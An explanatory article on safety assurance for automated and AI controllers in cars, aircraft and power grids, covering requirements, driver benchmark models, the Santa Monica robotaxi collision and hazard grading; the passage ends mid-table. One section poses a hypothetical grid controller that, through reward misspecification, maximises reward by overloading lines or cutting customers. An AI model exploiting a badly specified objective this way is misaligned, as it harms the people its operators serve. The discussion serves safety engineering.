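# Safety assurance for AI that controls cars, aircraft and power grids

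## The three kinds of controller and the question asked of them

Safety assurance means establishing that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use, both before it enters service and for as long as it remains in service. Engineers and regulators have done this for cars, aircraft and electricity grids for decades, mostly with machines whose every response follows rules written by a programmer. Some newer controllers contain parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, and the older methods need to be changed to work on those parts.

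The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says that a laptop crash is little more than a nuisance, but that it matters far more that an AI system "does what you want it to do" when it controls your car, your airplane or your power grid. It also lists pacemakers and automated trading. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, wrote this in the mid-2010s, after a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico. It treated the problem as a near-term one, separate from the prospect of machines that surpass people at every cognitive task. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, expressed the same idea in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), writing that AI systems should be "robust and beneficial, doing what we want them to do".

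### Four questions

The same conference produced a research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The agenda sorts the ways an AI system can fail to do what its makers want into four areas. Verification concerns whether the system meets its written requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity, which engineers more often call validation, concerns whether those requirements lead to the behavior people wanted ("Did I build the right system?"), since a system can meet all of them and still behave in ways nobody wanted. Security concerns deliberate manipulation by unauthorized people. Control concerns whether people can fix a system that turns out to have been built wrong ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

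The first two questions have a simple logical form. A verification result states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even when the result is correct, the system can do harm if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a braking controller proven to stop in time on dry asphalt may not do so on ice, and a car that must never cross a solid line will wait behind a broken-down lorry until it is moved. Russell and colleagues point out that no proof removes the problem of wrong requirements, because "desirable" has no formal definition against which to check ψ.

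They also explain why φ is harder to deal with here than in ordinary programming. Designers fully understand the computer that conventional software runs on, but they only partly know the roads a car will drive on. One workaround is to prove that the system acts correctly given the information it has, though this doesn't show that the information is right.

### A loop, and what training changes

Like a thermostat, all three controllers repeatedly sense the state of the world, decide on a response and act, which changes what they sense next. These loops differ in how fast they run and how messy the world they measure is. It matters a great deal for safety whether a person comes between the decision and the action.

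The deciding part may consist of written rules or include a learned component, usually a neural network. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. The input passes through layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers x by the weights in W, adds the offsets in b and replaces negative results with zero, which is written max(0, Wx + b). For example, a network can take pixel brightnesses as input and produce scores for "cyclist" or "traffic cone". Engineers train it by repeatedly feeding in labelled examples, measuring the error and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning uses rewards and penalties instead of labels. A program takes actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible over time. Nobody would permit this trial and error on a motorway or a live grid, so engineers mostly run it in simulation.

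Either way, training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that no engineer chose and nobody can read as a list of rules. There are often many millions of them. With conventional code, a regulator can ask a programmer which requirement a given line serves. With a trained model, regulators have to assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Retraining on newer data changes the weights, which raises the question again.

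### The car

An automated car senses with cameras and radar, and often with lidar, which measures distance by laser. Perception software turns the signals into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and a final, fairly conventional stage converts the plan into steering angle and brake pressure. Errors at one stage affect the stages after it, so a planner with faultless rules can still drive into a pedestrian whom the perception software has labelled a plastic bag.

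Perception is nearly always learned, because nobody has written rules that can recognise a person in a camera image in any clothing, posture and light. Developers usually train the prediction stage too. For planning, some write rules or solve an optimisation problem, others train a network, and a few train a single network to do everything from processing camera images to steering. A single network may produce no intermediate list of objects for an inspector to examine.

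J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, covers how much of the driving the car does and how much its driver does.

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human; the car may warn or brake briefly | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human and car: the car does one of the two | Human | Human |
| 2 | Car | Human | Human |
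| 3 | Car | Car | Human, when the car requests it |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, wherever a human could drive | Car | Car |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within stated conditions while no human watches the road. A level describes how the manufacturer intended to divide the work between human and machine, not how well the car drives. Product names are a poor guide to the level. Tesla has sold a Level 2 system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), while Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4.

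The stated conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. A robotaxi company might restrict its cars to certain mapped streets, below a certain speed, with no snow on the ground. In the terms of the four questions, the ODD is φ written so that a company can publish it and a regulator can read it. φ can stop holding during a drive. A burst water main, for example, can take a street out of the ODD in a minute, and the car has to detect this. A Level 4 car must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped at the roadside. A Level 3 car may first prompt its driver, who may have been reading, to take the wheel. Russell and colleagues identified this transition between automated and human control as a promising subject for research.

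Learned components are therefore more directly involved in controlling cars than aircraft or power grids. In a robotaxi, they identify pedestrians, and the car brakes or fails to brake without a person approving the decision.

### The aircraft

An airliner's automation has an easier measurement task than a car's. Its sensors measure airspeed, altitude, attitude and position, a small set of numbers with known error ranges, and the automation does not have to detect road users such as cyclists.

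The autopilot has several modes, such as holding an altitude, following a heading or tracking the radio beam to a runway. The pilot selects a mode and sets the target. The software compares the target with the measurement and moves the control surfaces to close the gap. In its simplest form, the command is K₁ × e + K₂ × (rate of change of e), where e is the gap and K₁ and K₂ are constants picked by an engineer. Real autopilots have more terms, but an engineer can still account for each one, unlike the millions of weights in a neural network.

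In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a second set of rules, called flight-control laws, applies even when the pilot flies by hand. Computers use these laws to translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Under what Airbus calls normal law, pulling back on the stick requests a certain load on the airframe, and the computers keep the aircraft within limits on bank and on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the airflow. If too many sensors or computers fail, the system switches to simpler laws with fewer protections, so pilots need to know which law is in force.

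None of this requires learning, and conventional automation can do a surprising amount. In August 2026, Dagouret reported in *Embraer Phenom 300EV certifié avec le système Garmin Emergency Autoland* that Brazilian, American and European authorities had certified a business jet that can land itself and brake automatically if its pilot becomes incapacitated. Dagouret does not attribute any of this to machine learning. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, told CNN for *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that automation in modern cockpits works "within a narrowly defined scope".

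No regulator appears to have certified a learned component for flight-critical control as of autumn 2026. *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, July 2026) says that commercial aviation "has not handed flight-critical decisions to machine-learning systems". PilotEye, which detects other aircraft by camera, has come closest to certification for any safety-critical role. Its developer, Daedalean, was seeking approval at design assurance level C, according to AIN (2025). Level C is the middle of a scale from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The certificate was due by the end of 2025. In October of that year AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, still knew of no certified safety-critical AI anywhere in civil aviation. PilotEye makes pilots aware of traffic and does not fly the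 aircraft, so even certifying it would not mean that a learned component had been approved for flight control. European rules for AI in aviation were still only a proposal in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

Airlines do use machine learning on the ground, where it suggests routes to dispatchers, detects trends in engine vibration that may justify an early repair, and marks possible dents in photographs of a fuselage for an inspector to examine.

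In one conspicuous experiment, the start-up Merlin Labs has fitted a Cessna Caravan with a system that uses a language model to understand instructions from a mock air traffic controller, replies by radio and flies the aircraft to touchdown. A CNN reporter who is also a pilot went along on a flight in 2026. The test pilot kept his hands off the controls, though he had to say "Authorize" before the aircraft turned to a new course. Merlin reports hundreds of test flights and is working towards certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. CNN's account does not make clear how much of the flying, as distinct from the radio work, depends on learned components.

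### The grid

In a power grid, supply has to match demand at every moment. Several control loops, rather than a single controller, maintain this balance, each on its own time scale.

Protective relays are the fastest controllers on a power grid. A relay measures current and voltage at one point of the network and trips a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, such as a tree across a line. This usually takes less than a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to intervene. Over the next few seconds, governors on individual generators respond to the change in frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

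Automatic generation control then restores the balance for a whole region. Every few seconds it computes the area control error, which in simplified form is

ACE = (actual export − scheduled export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency).

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, for how strongly the region's output and demand respond to frequency. Suppose a region exports 480 megawatts instead of the scheduled 500, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and B is −50. The first term is −20 and the second is −10, so the region is 30 megawatts short, and the program signals the region's generators to produce more.

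Dispatch is an optimisation, typically run every five minutes, that finds the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand while keeping every line within its limits. Under the N-1 criterion, those limits must also hold after the loss of any single major element. Control-room operators oversee these programs. They switch lines, call up reserves and, if necessary, order blackouts in some districts to protect the rest.

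These layers are conventional control engineering. Texas offers a well-documented example of what machine learning adds. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT, manages about 90 per cent of the state's electricity demand, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes the tools it uses from those it is only considering. ERCOT runs two forecasting tools, one for the charge left in the grid's batteries and one for the demand of large flexible consumers. Both average the predictions of several models, many of them built from decision trees, and forecast up to a week ahead. A neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT was also developing a detector for faulty market prices, and was considering faster calculation of safe power flows and language models that recommend emergency actions to staff.

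The price detector shows why the label "advice" can be misleading. ERCOT found that most of the faulty prices came from wrong input data to the dispatch program, and that some errors could escape its rule-based checks for over six months. Dispatch is conventional software, but even when it runs exactly as written, bad input can produce a bad result. A learned forecast that fed straight into dispatch would have the same influence over generators, even if it were labeled advice, unless somebody checked it first.

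Practice elsewhere seems similar. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, by a working group of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers. The group selected five mature or sought-after uses: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid will stay stable after a disturbance, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images and relieving congested lines. Most of these uses inform control-room staff. A white paper on AI in real-time operations from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) also focuses on these staff. The survey answers date from late 2022 and early 2023, so practice may well have changed since.

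Grid operators also have practical reasons for caution. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done. NERC's security standards also restrict ERCOT's use of cloud computing, where much machine learning runs. Security, the third of the four questions, therefore limits what engineers can try before verification begins.

### Who "you" are

The institute's sentence refers to a single "you", but in practice the operator (the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts) is several parties who want different things.

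The people affected by a robotaxi want different things from it. The passenger wants to arrive soon. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and obeys, arriving with its passenger covered in vomit and helicopters in pursuit. The company that runs the car wants to avoid such a chase, as well as lawsuits. Russell and colleagues observed that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 letters of thanks. A manufacturer could therefore have reason to hold back a car that would benefit the public. Pedestrians give the car no instructions and have to rely on the regulator to protect their interests.

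In aviation, people also disagree about who should be in the cockpit. Merlin's chief executive told CNN that human error still causes 80 per cent of aviation accidents, and offers his system as a remedy. Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union for the United States and Canada, answered that technology will never be a substitute for two well-trained, rested pilots. Flight-control laws already restrict pilots' authority in a narrower way. When a pilot pulls the stick all the way back and the computers hold the wing short of a stall, they apply a limit that the manufacturer set and a regulator approved, on the assumption that the pilot would not want to stall.

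When electricity supply runs short, a grid's control room disconnects some customers so that the others keep their power. The disconnected customers haven't agreed to this at the time, but a rule set in advance overrides their wishes. Cars need such rules too. Russell and colleagues asked how a vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive damage to property, and whether national standards should govern that choice.

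## Turning what operators want into requirements

Nobody can test whether a car "drives safely" or a control room "keeps the lights on" until somebody has written down what would count as failure. Engineers therefore break such goals down into requirements with a measurable pass mark. Each step makes the goal easier to test but narrows what it covers. For example, "don't hit pedestrians" might become a requirement that, on dry roads at up to 50 km/h, the car stops before touching any adult who walks into its path at least 30 metres ahead. To meet this requirement, the perception software might have to report the person within half a second, and the brakes would have to reach full force soon afterwards. A test team can check all of this with a dummy on a closed track. But the requirement leaves out children, people who run, and people who step out from behind a van ten metres ahead, all of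 whom the original goal covered.

A system can fail by breaking a requirement. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's robotaxis drove past such buses even after a software fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A system can also fail because a requirement is wrong or missing. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the example of an automated car that parks across two spaces in a busy multi-storey car park. The parking would pass a test based on time-to-collision, a common safety measure of how many seconds remain before two objects would meet if both held their course and speed.

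### Better than average, or competent and careful

Developers and regulators mostly define "safe" for cars by comparison with human drivers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this, following a draft international standard. A developer can set an upper limit on how often something bad happens, such as one hazardous act in a given number of driving hours, or it can specify a reference driver and require the car to prevent every crash that driver would have prevented.

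The popular target of beating the average human crash rate is a limit on frequency. It is easy to explain and concerns what people care about, how many of them get hurt. It is also fairly undemanding, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Meeting it can also leave some places more dangerous, because the target covers only the total. If human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 95 on ordinary streets and 5 outside schools, a robotaxi fleet that has 40 on ordinary streets and 20 outside schools over the same distance meets the target with 40 per cent fewer crashes, but has four times as many outside schools.

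An average safety figure is more useful to some people than to others. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the online insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and judged its Full Self-Driving software so much safer than human driving that it warranted a 50 per cent rate cut. An average suits an insurer well because its costs depend on total claims, though this average describes the software together with the driver who has to supervise it. A parent needs to know how safe the software is on the street outside the school, which an average doesn't show.

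UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, takes the reference-driver approach, requiring the automated system to do at least as well as a "competent and careful" human. Because that phrase can't be tested directly, an annex supplies two mathematical driver models. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models are meant to separate preventable situations, in which the automated system must avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones.

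In the simpler model, the driver starts to react to a car cutting in from the next lane once that car strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In those 1.15 seconds, a car at 100 km/h covers about 32 metres. The driver then brakes hard, at 7.6 m/s², but only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes gently when a situation starts to look unsafe and harder when a crash is imminent.

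Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers, deleted the human's braking from each recording and let each model brake instead. The simpler model generally braked later than the humans had, and it crashed in three of the 38 events. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. The simpler model therefore seems not quite competent and the fuzzy model overly careful, though both are meant to represent a "competent and careful" driver. The researchers used only events in which the human had avoided a crash, so no model could have crashed less often than the humans. But only 3 of the 685 events they started from were crashes,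 so this selection probably explains little of the difference.

Neither model covers much of what people mean by careful driving, because a lot of it happens before there is any reason to brake. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* describes a careful driver as one who follows traffic laws, anticipates hazards and drives defensively, and a competent driver as one with the skill and judgment to control the car and adapt to the road.

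Waymo has built a more demanding reference driver model for its own use, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that no real person drives like this, because everybody looks away from the road sometimes. In each test scenario they simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count the best of the three outcomes. Waymo's software has to match or beat the model on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar conflicts, and separately for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so a good score in one group can't make up for a bad score in another. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk for the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

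Some of the choices behind this test are value judgments. A simulated crash counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10 per cent for an adult pedestrian or 1.5 per cent for a child. The test covers only conflicts that another road user starts by doing something surprising, and it does not assess whether the car should already have slowed down.

### A following distance derived from physics

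Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took a different route. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and they proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which rests on equations of motion and worst-case assumptions. The best-known rule sets the gap behind another car. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a for all of that time. It then brakes at b_own or harder until it stops. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

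d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2 × b_own) − u² / (2 × b_lead),

where v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front and b_lead is the hardest braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres before braking and reaches 21 m/s, so it needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is two seconds of travel at 20 m/s.

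The gap depends heavily on the assumed values. If the rear car can count on braking at 8 m/s² as well, the gap falls to about 13 metres. If the response time is 1.5 seconds, it rises to about 73 metres. Somebody has to choose these values, and the choice determines how cautious the car will be. Caution also has a drawback, because other drivers in busy traffic will move into a 73-metre gap and the car will have to keep dropping back.

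Such a rule is attractive because mathematicians can prove things about it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses RSS in a form that a theorem-proving program can check, and proves that cars following the model do not collide in the direction of travel. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) summarises the broader promise of RSS, which is that there would be no accidents if all the cars in traffic obeyed the rules. The same paper points out that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

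The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If worn tyres allow the rear car to brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, it needs about 59 metres, more than the 40 it has kept. The formula also treats the distance and speed of the car ahead as known, but perception software estimates them and can get them wrong. Human drivers haven't agreed to follow RSS, either. A following distance also protects only against a car already in view. RSS has another rule about taking care where visibility is limited, but applying it requires deciding where a child might be hidden and how fast that child might run.

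### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not regulate. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into a side street. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but the front right of the car hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

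Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If this is right, the benefit is considerable, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, and at 6 mph it is less than a fifth of what it is at 14 mph. However, the speed at impact is Waymo's own figure, and the NTSB has not published one.

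In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman objects to the comparison. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. He infers that Waymo's claim rests on NIEON or something like it. He points out that such a model covers only what happens once the child is visible. A careful driver who sees a school at drop-off time slows down before that, because children ordinarily step out between cars there. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

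Rough arithmetic supports him. Under steady braking, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds depends only on the braking force and the distance. The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so that difference was 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked in the same way. The real braking was surely less steady, and both speeds are approximate. Still, slowing by 2 mph beforehand might have prevented the collision, and 15 mph was the speed limit on the stretch of road that ended about 40 feet before the crash site.

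The speed limit at the site itself was 25 mph, so the robotaxi was well within it. Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, told KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. This is a fair point about the average driver, but it doesn't answer Koopman, who compares the robotaxi with a careful driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* treats the careful and competent driver as a stronger standard than the driver who is always attentive, and the robotaxi quite possibly met only the weaker standard. The published facts don't show why the car was doing 17 mph. It may have slowed for the school, or it may still have been speeding up after the turn.

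The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is asking much the same question as Koopman. It opened an investigation five days after the crash, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That document describes the SUV as double-parked, and Koopman's argument relied on it. The NTSB, which had video from the car and the school, instead describes a queue at a stop sign. This changes the scene a little, but a line of cars outside a school at half past eight is also a reason to expect children.

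NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in them and how its cars detect groups of children. Waymo's answers are blank in the public copy of its reply, so outsiders can't tell whether it never wrote a requirement to slow down near a school at drop-off time or wrote one that the software failed to meet. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause in its March 2026 account.

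### The cheapest grid that survives a loss

Grid operators can write down much of what they want exactly. Let gᵢ be the output of generator i and cᵢ its cost per megawatt-hour, let D be the demand, and let fₗ be the flow on line l and Fₗ the most that line may carry. Leaving out some details, such as the limits of each generator, the dispatch program has to

minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ (total cost)

subject to Σ gᵢ = D (power balance),

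|fₗ| ≤ Fₗ for every line l (line limits),

|fₗ(k)| ≤ Fₗ for every remaining line l after the loss of any single element k (the N-1 criterion).

Here fₗ(k) is the flow that line l would carry once element k had gone.

Suppose three identical lines connect a group of small hydroelectric stations to a city. Each line can carry 100 megawatts, and the flow divides equally among them. The city needs 280 megawatts. Hydro power costs $20 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant inside the city produces power at $80. Without the N-1 criterion, hydro supplies everything at a cost of $5,600 an hour, and each line carries 93 megawatts. If a storm brings down one line, the other two have to carry 140 megawatts each. They overheat, relays disconnect them, and the city loses power. With the criterion, any two lines must be able to carry all the hydro power, so hydro supplies 200 megawatts and gas the other 80.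 This costs $10,400 an hour, $4,800 more, but the city can lose any one line without a blackout.

The goal "keep the lights on" has become the requirement "survive the loss of any one element". This criterion does not cover a storm that takes out two lines at once, and it treats a line in calm weather the same as a line in the path of a wildfire. It doesn't specify which districts should lose power first when supply runs short. The program also depends on accurate input data, as the faulty prices in Texas showed.

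### When a price replaces a limit

In the dispatch problem above, the line limits are absolute, and no saving can justify breaking one. Reinforcement learning usually works differently, because the designer has to combine everything that matters into a single number, the reward. Imagine that a research team trains a controller for the same small grid in simulation and gives it, for each hour,

reward = −(generation cost) − p × (megawatts of overload) − q × (megawatts of customers disconnected).

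One line is already down, so the other two can carry 200 megawatts in total. For each megawatt of demand above that, the controller can use gas for $80, overload the lines with hydro power for $20 plus the penalty p, or disconnect customers for q. If the team sets p at $30 and q very high, overloading is cheapest at $50, so training will produce a controller that overloads the lines by 80 megawatts. If p is very high and q is $50, training will produce one that disconnects 80 megawatts of customers while the gas plant stands idle. In both cases the controller earns the highest reward available, and the mistake, which researchers call reward misspecification, is in the prices the team set.

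The ratio between the two penalties matters as well as their size, so making both enormous doesn't solve the problem. Most lines can carry a small overload safely for a while. Suppose the overload penalty p is $10,000, the blackout penalty q is $5,000 and the gas plant needs half an hour to start. The controller then earns the highest reward by blacking out some customers to avoid an overload of a few megawatts, which the lines could have carried until the plant was running. The reward also ignores who loses power, so the controller may cut off the same district every time, and it gives hospitals no priority over other customers. The team can add a term for each of these things, but it must then decide how large each new penalty should be.

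Conventional dispatch programs also contain penalty prices, because they have to produce a schedule even when none satisfies every limit. An engineer can look up the price and work out when the program would accept an overload. In a trained controller, the same trade-off is spread across the weights, so the team has to discover it by experiment.

### Who has the last word in the cockpit

Airliner manufacturers faced a similar choice between preventing unsafe actions and discouraging them, long before anyone proposed learned components for the job. They all want to keep pilots from stalling the aircraft or overstressing its structure. Airbus set limits that the pilot cannot exceed in normal law, the default flight-control mode. On an A320, the computers hold the bank angle to 67 degrees and the load to 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g). Boeing required that 777 pilots always be able to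 override the protections. Past about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can go further.

Supporters of the override often point to a China Airlines 747 that fell into a dive over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice what an Airbus would allow, and landed a badly damaged aircraft. A limit on g might have left them too little height to recover. But a limit on bank angle might have stopped the aircraft from rolling into the dive. Supporters of limiters argue that they let a frightened pilot close to the ground pull the stick all the way back and get the most lift the wing can give, without having to judge how close the stall is.

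Hard limits depend on the sensors being right. In 2014 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in position as it climbed out of Bilbao. Because the two frozen sensors gave matching readings, the computers rejected the third, which was working. The computers then calculated that a stall was near and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. On the 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor was enough to set off similar nose-down commands, with fatal results. The A321's software did what its requirements specified, but they were based on the false assumption that two sensors would not fail in the same way at once. European regulators then ordered an emergency procedure in which crews facing this fault switch off two of the three air-data units. This forces the aircraft out of normal law and removes the protection, so Airbus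 pilots can override the limits if they recognise the fault in time.

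## Finding hazards and setting a tolerable risk

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. A good analysis exposes false assumptions, like the one about the A321's sensors, before the system enters service. Engineers list the system's functions, work out how each could fail or give misleading output, grade how severe the harm would be and set a limit on how often it may happen. The grade also determines how carefully they must develop the parts involved, so a mistake in grading affects all the later work.

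### Grading a failure in an aircraft

Engineers grade misleading information separately from lost information, and often more severely. For example, an airliner's cockpit shows both pilots their airspeed. If the displays go blank, the pilots notice at once and can fly by engine power and the angle of the nose. If one display shows a wrong number, they can compare it with the other and with a standby instrument. But if both displays show a believable wrong number, nothing prompts the pilots to doubt it, and they may slow down until the wing stalls.

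Aviation regulators attach a probability limit and a design assurance level to each grade.

| Grade | Effect | Must be rarer than, per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Smaller margin or much more work for the crew; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
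| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The limit of one in a billion per hour comes from dividing up a target for the whole aircraft, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion. The 100 is an assumption, not a count from a particular aircraft. European regulators expect that a failure this rare will not happen in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, according to Sassofia (2024), a training firm. If all aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours in total, a failure with exactly this rate would have about a one in ten chance of happening.

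No test programme could fly enough hours to demonstrate such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works down to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with one broken part and follows the consequences upwards.

Suppose each of two airspeed channels gives a wrong but believable reading once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit for catastrophic failures. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both channels, such as ice or a repeated maintenance mistake, the chance rises to about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. Nearly all the risk then comes from shared causes, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

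Regulators use design principles as well as risk calculations. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance that applied to the 737 MAX, a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing.

Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions occur, so regulators set a level of rigour for developing software instead of a failure rate. Under the standard DO-178C, a manufacturer of level A software must trace the code to requirements, test the effect of each condition in every decision, and have people who did not write the code check much of the work. Level D carries far fewer obligations. The standard is hard to apply to a neural network because engineers can't trace each weight to a requirement.

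### Grading a failure in a car

ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in a car's electronics, has engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from 0 for no injuries to 3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the car is in the relevant situation on almost every drive. Controllability runs from 0 to 3, where 1 means that at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm and 3 means that fewer than 90 per cent could.

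The three numbers determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding the numbers gives the same answer when none of them is zero. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

An ASIL grade can depend as much on engineers' assumptions about a human driver as on the machine. Suppose the system that keeps a car's distance on the motorway stops braking and sounds a clear warning. If a driver is watching the road, engineers might score this failure 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 1 for controllability, which makes it ASIL B. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, controllability becomes 3 and the same fault requires ASIL D.

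For ASIL D, the standard's target for random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours for each hazard, ten times looser than aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. Americans spend very roughly 100 billion hours a year driving. If every car only just met the target, failures leading to any given hazard would happen about 1,000 times a year.

### When nothing has broken

Both scales work best when a hazard comes from a broken part. But a car's neural network might classify a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of plywood across the road as a road sign, even though the camera takes a clear picture and the brakes work. An engineer can look up how often a camera fails, but not how often this mistake will happen, because that depends on how often people carry plywood across roads and how the network classifies each of them. Duplicating parts, the usual remedy for failures, doesn't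 help, since a second computer running the same network would make the same mistake.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. For harm that a system can do without any fault, carmakers use a companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Such harm can happen because the system's sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether the system handles them safely and whether the developer knows about them.

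| | The system handles the scenario safely | The system may cause harm |
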